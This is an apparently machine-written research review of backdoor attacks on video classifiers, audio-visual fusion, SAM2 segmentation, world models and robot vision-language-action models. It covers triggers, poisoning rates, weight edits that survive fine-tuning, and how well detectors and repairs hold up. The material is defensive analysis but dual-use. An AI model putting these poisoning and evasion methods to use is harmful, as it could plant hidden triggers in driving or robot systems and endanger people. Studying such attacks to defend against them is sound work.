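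Some video classifiers also use sound to recognize actions such as playing an instrument. Earlier attacks on audio models used sounds too low or too high for people to hear. Hammoud and colleagues consider this unrealistic because audio models usually filter out those frequencies. They instead used two quiet sounds within the range of human hearing, a steady 800 Hz tone and noise between 5,000 and 6,000 Hz.

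Hammoud and colleagues trained an audio classifier on Kinetics-Sounds. It received the soundtrack as a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are present at each moment. The attack success rate was 96.4% with the tone and 96.0% with the noise. Clean accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.2% with the tone and 47.6% with the noise. They describe both sounds as imperceptible, but their main experiments include no listening test.

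#### Combining sound and picture

Hammoud and colleagues then combined audio and video networks in two ways. In early fusion, a new classifier learns to make a single prediction from both networks' features. In late fusion, each network makes its own prediction and the system adds their scores. The table shows the attack success rates across the two sound triggers and eight video triggers, including patches and the three technical faults.

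| Where the attacker put the trigger | Early fusion | Late fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 92.2–93.7% | 71.0–77.9% |
| Picture only | 98.2–99.8% | 63.4–75.1% |
| Both | 99.8–100% | 99.3–100% |

When only one network has a backdoor, late fusion still includes the clean network's prediction, so the attack succeeds only if the backdoored network is confident enough to outweigh it, as with color and flow. In early fusion, the final classifier can learn to base its output on one set of features alone whenever that set contains the trigger.

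The classifier probably learns this from poisoned examples, but the paper does not state whether the classifier's training data included any. If it trained only on clean data and still inherited the backdoor, a user who downloads a single backdoored network and combines it with a clean one would be at risk.

The sound attack did slightly better than the picture attacks under late fusion, even though the audio network was only 49.2% accurate without an attack, compared with 81.4% for the video network. The influence of a backdoored network therefore depends on how strongly it responds to the trigger, and a network that classifies ordinary videos poorly can still do harm.

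Hammoud and colleagues suggest late fusion as a defense for someone who pays an outsider to train the most expensive network and trains the others in-house. This would reduce the risk, but an attack that succeeds at least 63% of the time is still a serious threat. The late-fusion model was also less accurate without an attack, at 80.3% compared with 84.7% for the early-fusion model. Hammoud and colleagues expect the defense to work better with more clean inputs, which could outweigh the backdoored one, but they tested only two.

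## Backdoors in pretrained video models

Large video models are expensive to train, so one party often trains a model and others build on it. An attacker could poison the unlabeled pretraining videos or the data used to adapt the model, or alter the finished weights.

A search of online preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that poisons a self-supervised encoder's pretraining videos. The search did not cover encoders pretrained on videos with captions, so attacks on those may exist. In their October 2026 paper on contrastive clustering, Zhou and colleagues review the poisoning of unlabeled data and mention image classification and object detection but not video.

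### What the image results suggest

A contrastive video encoder learns to give similar features to two clips of the same video. A trigger patch in every frame would appear in both clips, so the attack should work much as it does on images. If the patch is in only a few frames, often only one clip will contain it. The effect of Saha and colleagues' attack almost disappeared when only one of the two views had the patch, so a video encoder would probably learn to ignore a brief trigger.

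VideoMAE is a masked autoencoder for video. In backdoor attacks on masked autoencoders for images, a single trigger patch mostly failed, but nine copies of the patch worked. In a video, a patch that stays in the same place appears in every frame, which might give the attacker a similar advantage. But if the model masks the same positions in every frame, it could hide all the copies at once.

An attacker who edits the weights can avoid this problem. Shen and colleagues altered a released masked image autoencoder, and their attack succeeded 96.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 when masking was off during the alteration, compared with 27.2% when it was on.

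These are predictions from still images. The attacks that researchers have tested on pretrained video models involve other kinds of model.

### Making an object disappear from a video

SAM2 is a public model that outlines an object throughout a video after the user marks it with a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a full outline. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) considers an attacker who fine-tunes SAM2 and publishes the result. The victim uses the whole model without retraining it. The attacker wants the model to find no object when the trigger is present, and the attack success rate is the share of frames in which the model draws no outline.

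They first tried four triggers from image attacks: a patch, a blended texture, slight warping and a change of frequencies. They altered 5% of the training data and paired the triggered frames with empty outlines. On DAVIS, a set of short videos, the attacks succeeded 3.4–4.0% of the time with point prompts and never with the other prompts. Similar triggers had succeeded more than 99% of the time against Hammoud and colleagues' video classifiers.

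Zhang, Sun and colleagues think the prompt is the reason, because it tells the model where the object is, so the encoder has little need to learn the trigger. They compared how training on a clean frame and on its triggered version would change the encoder. In the ordinary patch attack, the two changes mostly pointed in similar directions.

Their own attack has two stages. The first fine-tunes the image encoder to map every triggered frame to the features of one chosen image, much as BadEncoder does. The second trains the decoder, which draws the outlines, to draw nothing when it receives those features. The table shows the results for the patch on DAVIS. The last column measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap on clean videos, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

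| Training | Success, point | Success, box | Success, full outline | Clean overlap, point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.642 |
| Ordinary patch attack | 3.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.548 |
| Encoder stage only | 94.4% | 94.5% | 39.5% | 0.389 |
| Decoder stage only | 3.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.512 |
| Both stages | 93.0% | 92.2% | 48.3% | 0.556 |

Nearly all of the backdoor is in the encoder, and the decoder stage mainly restores performance on clean videos. An empty outline may be an easy target, because a decoder might draw nothing when given features it cannot decode. When the target was instead a circle in the middle of the frame, the predicted outline overlapped with it by only 42% on average with point prompts.

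Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried five defenses: fine-tuning on up to 10% of the training data, pruning, spectral signatures, STRIP and a newer method that adjusts the model's internal features. With point prompts, the attack's success rate never fell below 91.5%, and it was 97.8% after the most extensive fine-tuning. But SAM2's encoder processes one frame at a time, so the attack is more like one on an image encoder than one on an encoder that has learned motion.

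### A rider who vanishes from the predicted future

A world model predicts how a scene will develop. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) attacks one called VaViM, which predicts the next frames from a car's front camera. A separate action module, VaVAM, uses VaViM's features to plan the car's path. The attacker can add videos to the data used to fine-tune VaViM. The victim then freezes VaViM and trains the action module on clean data.

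Each training sample has eight frames. To poison a sample, the attacker inserts an oncoming delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames and leaves the last four unchanged, so the rider vanishes. VaViM needs no labels because it learns to predict the later frames from the earlier ones. An attacker who edits the video therefore controls both the input and the target the model is trained to predict, as in a poisoned-label attack. Of the tested attacks, this one comes closest to poisoning self-supervised video pretraining, although it starts from a model that has already been pretrained.

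The table shows how often each failure occurred when the rider was visible in all four input frames.

| Poisoned share of fine-tuning data | Rider missing from all predicted frames | Car keeps going when it should slow or yield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

The clean model's results support the idea that the action module inherits the error. When the rider disappeared from the clean model's prediction, the planned path kept going in about two-thirds of cases, compared with about 6% when the rider remained.

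Similar objects also trigger the backdoor. A rider in blue vanished 34.2% of the time and a yellow bicycle vanished 39.9% of the time, well below the rate for the yellow rider but above the clean model's 18.8%.

The size of the test is unclear because Shuai and colleagues list 28 validation windows for the 5% attack, but no whole number of windows out of 28 gives 92.5%. They measured planned paths, not the behavior of a car that reacts to new frames as it drives, and they tested no defenses.

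### World models that control simulated robots

Two papers from September 2026 describe attacks that alter the weights of world models. *When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) uses LeWorldModel, which learns from raw pixels to predict the features of the next image after a given action. A planner compares the predicted results of many possible actions and carries out the best one.

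BadEncoder gives triggered images fixed features. Here the attacker also has to alter the model's predictions so that the target action looks best, because the planner chooses the action. On a simulated arm, with no retraining by the victim, the altered model succeeded in 78% of clean trials (81% for the original model) and in 10.7% of trials with the trigger, a red patch.

In a second test, the victim trained a new controller on clean data inside an altered copy of DreamerV3, another world model. The controller's score for making a simulated figure walk was 961 without the patch and 42 with it. A controller trained with an unaltered world model scored 940 with the patch, so the patch alone does not explain the failure. This comparison is important because unaltered models can also be fragile. In *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026), a faint change to LeWorldModel's goal image cut its success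 rate on a pushing task from 87% to 32% without a backdoor.

Riaño and colleagues tried clean fine-tuning, two kinds of pruning and a form of distillation. After ordinary fine-tuning, the arm took the attacker's action in 39% of triggered steps, down from 95%, but it still completed its task in only 8% of triggered trials. Much more aggressive fine-tuning removed the backdoor from DreamerV3 but lowered its clean score to about 650–670. STRIP, applied to LeWorldModel's encoder, separated triggered from clean images perfectly until the attacker trained the model to evade it. DECREE was reliable only when the defender knew which features the attacker had chosen. Even with a perfect detector, a moving robot would still need an action to take after a trigger is detected.

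In *TrojanWorld*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2026) altered only the world model, which the victim used with the original controller without retraining either. The trigger was a magenta sphere in the simulated scene, visible for about 16% of each trial. They measured error as how far the robot's actions were from the attacker's target. With DreamerV3, the average error on two standard tasks was 0.03 while the sphere was visible and 0.14 after it disappeared, compared with about 0.96 for an unaltered model.

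An image classifier without memory could not behave this way, because it processes each image independently. The effect also depends on the type of agent. TD-MPC2 plans its actions as it goes and keeps less memory of earlier images, and its error returned almost to normal once the sphere was gone.

Huang, Liang and colleagues tested three defenses on DreamerV3. Fine-pruning weakened the lasting effect but not the response to a visible sphere. Versions of Neural Cleanse and SHINE, which retrains an agent to rely less on suspicious features, left the attack almost unchanged.

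### Robot models that users fine-tune

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Users usually fine-tune them for their own robots and tasks, which can erase a backdoor. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for a place where the backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

The INFUSE attack trains a backdoor into a model before its release, and the victim then fine-tunes the model on clean demonstrations. INFUSE trains the backdoor only into the vision and language parts because fine-tuning changes them little. In measurements on clean models, fine-tuning changed these parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements.

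A typical trigger was a blue mug in the scene. After clean fine-tuning on four sets of simulated tasks, a robot using the model OpenVLA-7B succeeded 92–98% of the time without the trigger and at most 5.4% with it. Under BadVLA, an earlier attack, the robot still succeeded 54–68% of the time when the trigger was present.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues report average "attack success rates" of 95.3% for INFUSE and 31.7% for BadVLA, but these figures mainly measure how much the task success rate falls when the trigger is present. A robot that drops the object counts the same as one that makes the attacker's chosen movement. They show that the trigger still stops the robot from doing its task, but not how precisely the attacker controls the robot.

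The location of the backdoor made a large difference. By the same measure, the result fell from 95.3% to 42.2% when the backdoor was trained into the whole model, and to 10.8% when it was trained into the parts that change most. INFUSE also worked on a real robot arm, whose success rate on three tasks fell from 44% to 8%, from 23% to 6%, and from 18% to 2%, although even the clean model averaged only 29.3%.

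INFUSE's score stayed at or above 87.5% in tests that compressed the images, added noise and reset up to 20% of the model's modules. The claim that it survives "arbitrary" fine-tuning is too strong, because the attack relies on the user leaving the vision and language parts almost unchanged. Heavily retraining those parts might remove the backdoor but perhaps also reduce accuracy, as happened with DreamerV3.

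### Testing the missing case

An experiment on self-supervised video pretraining could follow Saha and colleagues' design for images. The experimenters would add the trigger to half the videos in one class, discard all the labels, and pretrain a contrastive encoder and a masked autoencoder of similar size. In Kinetics-400, which has 400 action classes, half of one class is only about 0.125% of the videos. A 100-class subset would raise this to about 0.5%, the rate in the original image experiment.

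Using a patch in every frame as the trigger would test whether the image attack also works on video. Using frame lag would test whether an encoder can learn a backdoor from timing alone, because lag leaves the image in each frame unchanged.

For the downstream task, the experimenters would freeze the encoder and train a small classifier to recognize the same 100 actions, using clean, labeled videos that were not part of pretraining. *LeVJEPA* (2026) evaluates frozen video encoders similarly, on Kinetics-400 and on Something-Something-v2, a dataset that tests motion recognition. Repeating the experiment on Something-Something-v2 would show whether the target class has to be recognizable from a single frame. The experimenters should also fine-tune the whole model to see whether a backdoor survives. *SEVERE++* (2025) tests video models both ways, with frozen encoders and with full fine-tuning.

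The most important control is an encoder pretrained on unaltered videos and tested with the same triggers, since some triggers cause errors even in models that have no backdoor. A second control would spread the same number of triggered videos over all the classes. The attack should fail in this case if it works by linking the trigger to the target class. A third would pretrain an image encoder on single frames from the poisoned videos, which might learn the patch but should not be able to learn the lag.

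If the attack fails, the experimenters could test whether the encoder is able to detect the trigger by training the same architecture with labels on the poisoned videos, after relabeling triggered videos from other classes as the target class. If that model learns the backdoor and the self-supervised one does not, the pretraining method is the likely reason. The whole experiment should cover several target classes and patches, because Saha and colleagues' success rates varied widely across class and patch pairs.

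## Which image defenses work on video classifiers

Most tests of defenses on video classifiers come from the papers that introduced the main attacks. Zhao and colleagues, Hammoud and colleagues and Li, Wang and colleagues each applied image defenses to models they had backdoored themselves. They wanted to show that their attacks survive, so they had little reason to adapt the defenses to video. They also worked under very different conditions:

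| | Zhao and colleagues | Hammoud and colleagues | Li, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | I3D | I3D | SlowFast |
| Poisoning rate | 0.3%, correct labels | 10%, changed labels | 20%, changed labels |
| Triggers | Optimized patch | Image triggers and video faults | Image triggers and a temporal trigger |
| Trigger inversion | Neural Cleanse | Not run | Neural Cleanse, TABOR, PT-RED |
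| Input test | None | STRIP | STRIP |
| Data filter | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Activation clustering |
| Repair | None | Pruning | Pruning and three other methods |

### Searching for the trigger

Li, Wang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse, TABOR and PT-RED. TABOR refines Neural Cleanse's search for an unusually small trigger, while PT-RED measures the total strength of the change a trigger makes instead of the number of pixels it affects. For all three, a score above 2 counts as a detection. The table gives the scores of the true target class.

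| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | PT-RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 134.1 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| Blended picture | 173.1 | 18.7 | 9.6 |
| Waves | 269.2 | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| Warping | 166.7 | 120.6 | 23.5 |
| Frequencies, same in every frame | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| Spread over time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

The first five triggers repeat in every frame, and the last is the group's own. The group writes that the three methods detected every attack except its own, which is a slight overstatement because TABOR gave the frequency trigger a score of only 1.9.

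The largest scores are so high partly because the formula uses the reciprocal of each trigger's size. Suppose the trigger for a typical class changes 1,000 pixels, give or take 100, and the trigger for the target class changes 50. If the formula used size directly, the target class would score 950/100, or 9.5. With reciprocals of 0.001 and 0.02, and a typical spread of about 0.0001, it scores 190. These scores therefore can't be compared with those for image encoders, and a score of 269 is not a hundred times better than one of 2.7.

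The group searched only the first ten of UCF-101's 101 classes to save computation, and the target was among those ten. A defender who picked ten classes at random would include the target about one time in ten. The group also gives no scores for clean models, so the false positive rate is unknown.

Neural Cleanse gave the I3D model with Zhao and colleagues' optimized patch a score below 2, although the patch seems like an easier case because it is small and always in the same corner. At 20×20 pixels, it is about the same size as the 21×21 white square that scored 134.1 in the other test. Zhao and colleagues' explanation is that the patterns Neural Cleanse finds affect the model's features in much the same way as their patch does. An optimization like the one that produced this patch can find a similar patch for any class, so the target class doesn't stand out. The white square has no natural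 connection to its target class, eye makeup, and works only because of the backdoor.

### The cost of searching a whole clip

Hammoud and colleagues left out Neural Cleanse because it takes a lot of computation on video. A color frame of 224×224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a clip of 32 such frames has about 4.8 million. The defender has to search this larger space separately for each class, and every step requires running the model on whole clips.

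The amount of computation, however, depends on what the defender assumes about the trigger. If the same pattern repeats in every frame, the defender has only 150,528 values to find. The full search is necessary only if the trigger changes over time. The other two groups did run Neural Cleanse, so the method is possible on video, though it takes a lot of computation.

A clip of fixed length has exactly as many frequency weights as pixel values, so Li, Wang and colleagues are wrong to say that the range of possible frequencies "extends infinitely". They use this claim to argue that their trigger would be hard to reconstruct even for a defender who knew that it was a change of frequencies. The trigger changes many pixels but only about 0.4% of the frequency weights, so a search for the fewest changed frequencies might find it. The defender may not need the exact frequencies, since the backdoor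 also responded to ones that the attacker never used. The group did not test such a search, and they rejected UNICORN, a more general method that learns what kind of change the trigger makes while searching for it, as needing too much computation for video.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research program, describes trigger inversion as arguably the program's most successful approach. It performed acceptably in more than half of the program's test rounds. In the image classification rounds, the probability that a detector ranked a backdoored model above a clean one ranged from 0.61 to 0.93 across teams and rounds. The report's results table also covers object detection, language and simulated agents, but not video.

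The limits they list also apply to the video attacks. The search assumes a consistent trigger that is small in feature space, needs a lot of computation and careful tuning, and works poorly on triggers that resemble ordinary data. Zhao and colleagues' patch exploits the last weakness by imitating real features of the target class. Some clean models also have natural triggers of this kind, which cause false alarms. One team in the program reduced these false alarms by dismissing any trigger whose features match the normal differences between two classes. On video, the same rule might dismiss Zhao and colleagues' optimized patch.

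Narrowing the search can also make scanning much faster. In one of the program's object detection rounds, older scanners such as Neural Cleanse took an average of 50 hours per model, but the time limit was ten minutes. A new scanner, ODSCAN, finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most likely pairs of classes and on patch-shaped triggers. K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with scanners that search every class in full. It works on one class at a time and favors those whose triggers are small or shrinking quickly. K-Arm might make it practical to scan all 101 classes of UCF-101. ODSCAN would miss a trigger that covers the whole clip, because it searches only for patches.

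Inspecting a model's weights doesn't require processing any clips. One of the program's teams found that the target class often has an unusually large sum of weights in the last layer, because features from inputs of every class have to map to it. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis works best on smaller models and when the defender has clean and backdoored models for comparison. It is much less effective on large, complex models. None of the three video papers tested weight analysis.

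### Testing videos in use

Li, Wang and colleagues set STRIP, which blends each suspect video with clean ones, to flag 15% of clean videos. It caught 93.5% of videos with the patch, 96.8% with the blended picture and 98.8% with the waves. It caught only 24.5% with warping, 24.9% with the frequency trigger and 25.7% with the temporal trigger, compared with the 15% that flagging videos at random at the same rate would catch.

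Even the good results would be hard to use. If 10 of 1,000 uploaded videos carried the patch, STRIP would flag about nine of them and about 150 clean videos.

Hammoud and colleagues also found that STRIP could detect the patch, but unlike Li, Wang and colleagues, they found that it could detect the frequency trigger too. In their test on I3D, predictions for blended videos with this trigger were far more consistent than those for clean videos. The backdoors' different strengths may explain the disagreement, since the frequency trigger succeeded 99.3% of the time on Hammoud and colleagues' model but only 83.4% on Li, Wang and colleagues' model. A trigger that sometimes fails on an unblended video is unlikely to control the prediction when another video covers half of its signal.

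This can't explain every miss, because STRIP rarely caught warping even though warping succeeded 95.3% of the time. Warping bends what is already in the frame without adding a pattern, and blending probably hides the bent edges under those of the other video.

STRIP also failed to separate clean videos from those whose triggers were ordinary faults such as lag or motion blur. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that natural-looking triggers resist image defenses, but their comparison changes both the kind of trigger and the number of frames containing it. The image triggers were in all 32 frames of a clip, whereas they put compression glitches and motion blur in five frames and lag in two or three. A patch in only two frames might escape STRIP too. Testing the patch and the blur in the same number of frames would show whether the kind of trigger matters.

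### Filtering the training videos

The two research groups that tried activation clustering obtained these results on UCF-101:

| Trigger | Poison found, Hammoud and colleagues | Poison found, Li, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 33.8% | 0% |
| Waves | 34.2% | 34.9% |
| Frequencies, same in every frame | 34.1% | 0% |
| Blended picture | – | 0% |
| Warping | – | 22.3% |
| Spread over time | – | 0% |
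| Frame lag | 0% | – |
| Motion blur | 0% | – |

The false positive rate was 13–15% in the first study and 8–12% in the second.

The zeros in the second study are probably due more to the poisoning rate than to the use of video. Li, Wang and colleagues' version splits each class in two and treats the smaller part as poisoned. Relabeling 20% of the training set puts about 2,000 poisoned videos in a class with only about 100 real ones, so even a perfect split would mark the real videos as poisoned. With the wave trigger, a third of the poisoned videos is roughly 700, so the split must have divided the poisoned videos themselves. Hammoud and colleagues compared the suspect videos with a clean set, which may explain why they found some of the patched ones.

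A defender with access to this training set would not need activation clustering, because the size of the target class would reveal the attack. Removing a third of the poison would also do little to stop it, because the temporal trigger still works on SlowFast with a quarter as much poison.

Spectral signatures did much better against Zhao and colleagues' clean-label attack, in which poisoned videos were a minority of the target class (30, alongside 71 clean ones). The filter removed 28 of the 30 when the attack used both the optimized patch and the faint distortion of the video, 29 when it used only the patch, and 12 when it used only the distortion. The patch therefore makes the attack effective but also easier to detect, because it moves the poisoned videos far from the clean ones in feature space. Zhao and colleagues do not report how many clean videos the filter removed, which matters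 because the class had only 71.

They argue that the attack could survive this filter because it still succeeds more than 40% of the time when less than 1% of the data is poisoned. This is plausible because the patch already resembles the target class to a clean model, so the model needs to learn little from the poisoned data. Li, Pang and colleagues' attack on image encoders also survived a filter that missed only 55 poisoned images.

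But the argument doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' own numbers. Their standard attack poisons 30 videos, which is only 0.3% of the data. Two poisoned videos are 0.02% of the data and 2% of the class, and they report that success falls sharply when less than 20% of the class is poisoned. They did not retrain the model on the filtered videos, which would have settled the question. Without that test, it seems more likely that spectral signatures would stop this attack.

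Augmentation does not require searching for poisoned videos, but it is a weak defense. It only cut the success rate of Zhao and colleagues' attack from 82.2% to 56.3%.

### Repairing the model

Li, Wang and colleagues tried four ways of removing a backdoor from SlowFast. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by the attack success rate.

| Trigger | No repair | Fine-pruning | Distillation | Decoupled training | Unlearning |
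|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 83.5% / 98.6% | 83.0% / 61.7% | 82.2% / 98.3% | 31.8% / 99.7% | 77.4% / 49.3% |
| Blended picture | 83.3% / 99.4% | 83.1% / 92.9% | 64.5% / 99.9% | 39.4% / 99.6% | 77.8% / 84.9% |
| Waves | 83.8% / 99.9% | 83.4% / 96.8% | 80.1% / 99.9% | 37.2% / 99.9% | 80.8% / 22.9% |
| Warping | 82.0% / 95.3% | 80.8% / 89.7% | 80.5% / 2.1% | 46.9% / 50.1% | 80.8% / 1.1% |
| Frequencies, same in every frame | 76.6% / 83.4% | 79.7% / 8.0% | 83.1% / 1.2% | 22.2% / 68.7% | 75.8% / 0.7% |
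| Spread over time | 81.0% / 97.9% | 80.8% / 86.8% | 75.4% / 86.1% | 41.9% / 97.3% | 81.0% / 97.9% |

Fine-pruning removed the 10% of neurons in one layer judged most likely to belong to the backdoor. It barely affected clean accuracy, but it stopped only the frequency trigger. Hammoud and colleagues pruned much further on Kinetics-Sounds, until clean accuracy fell to chance, and the attacks still succeeded at very high rates. Attack success at that point means little, because a model that assigned every video to the target class would produce the same result. Still, the test showed that pruning damaged clean accuracy without first weakening the backdoor.

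The distillation method trains the poisoned model to imitate a teacher network that handles clean videos correctly. It almost eliminated the warping and frequency backdoors but left the patch, blended-picture and wave backdoors intact.

Decoupled training failed completely, but this was not a fair test of the method. The original method first trains most of the network without labels, then trains the last layers with labels, and finally fine-tunes the whole network on the samples whose labels seem most reliable. To save time, Li, Wang and colleagues trained the network for five passes through the data to recognize how far a video had been rotated. They then trained the last layers for five passes on all the labels and skipped the final step, which would have set aside mislabeled videos. The short training also explains why clean accuracy fell to between 22% and 47%.

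Unlearning was the most effective repair. It adds a reconstructed trigger to clean videos, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on them. Neural Cleanse introduced this repair, but here the triggers came from PT-RED. Unlearning nearly eliminated two backdoors and weakened three others, but lowered clean accuracy by up to six percentage points. For the temporal trigger, attack success and clean accuracy are exactly the same as before the repair. PT-RED had not flagged that model, so the researchers may never have carried out the repair on it.

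Distillation and STRIP work against different triggers. STRIP caught more than 93% of videos with the patch, the blended picture or the waves, the three image triggers that survived distillation. It mostly missed warping and the frequency trigger, which distillation removed. Using both might therefore cover all five image triggers, but nobody has reported testing the combination. It would keep STRIP's false positive rate of 15%, and distillation lowered clean accuracy to 64.5% in one case. Neither method stops the temporal trigger.

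### Newer detectors

A limited search in December 2026 found no detector built specifically for video classifiers. The closest is *TMT* (October 2026), a detector for robot models that receive camera images and written instructions. One part learns what the model's internal representations of the input normally look like, and the other learns how they normally change from one layer to the next. Both parts learn from runs without triggers, and neither changes the robot's model. While the robot works, the detector raises an alarm if either part finds something unusual.

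This approach does not need a list of classes or assume that the trigger is small or repeats in every frame. Video transformers also divide their input into pieces and process them layer by layer, so the method could probably be adapted to them. It is unknown whether it would detect a trigger as faint as the one used by Li, Wang and colleagues. An attacker who controls training might also make the representations look normal, as DRUPE does with image encoders.

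Results from video generation are a reason to be cautious about reusing detectors built for other models. *BadAction* (September 2026) describes a backdoor in interactive video generators that responds to a user's actions. The researchers tested two detectors made for diffusion models on 100 backdoored and 100 clean samples, with the false positive rate set at 5%. T2IShield found 50% of the backdoored samples and UFID found 18%. T2IShield's reported precision of 98% implies only one false alarm among the 100 clean samples, so a looser threshold might have found more of the backdoored ones.

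### Results by defense and trigger

| Defense | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Five image triggers repeated in every frame | Detected all five on SlowFast |
| Neural Cleanse | Optimized patch | Missed |
| Neural Cleanse, TABOR, PT-RED | Spread over time | Missed by all three |
| STRIP | Patch, blended picture, waves | Caught 93.5–98.8%, with 15% false positives |
| STRIP | Warping, spread over time | Caught about 25%, with 15% false positives |
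| STRIP | Frequencies, same in every frame | Detectable on I3D; caught 24.9% on SlowFast |
| STRIP | Ordinary video faults | Missed |
| Activation clustering | Image triggers, spread over time | Found 0–35% of the poison |
| Activation clustering | Frame lag, motion blur | Found none |
| Spectral signatures | Optimized patch | Removed 28 of 30 poisoned videos; no retraining |
| Augmentation | Optimized patch | Cut success from 82.2% to 56.3% |
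| Pruning | All types tested | Stopped only the frequency trigger, and only on SlowFast |
| Distillation | Warping, frequencies | Cut success to about 2% or less |
| Distillation | Patch, blended picture, waves, spread over time | Success stayed at 86% or more |
| Decoupled training, simplified | Image triggers, spread over time | Success stayed at 50% or more; clean accuracy fell below 50% |
| Unlearning | Warping, frequencies | Cut success to about 1% |
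| Unlearning | Waves, patch, blended picture | Cut success to 22.9%, 49.3% and 84.9% |
| Unlearning | Spread over time | No change |
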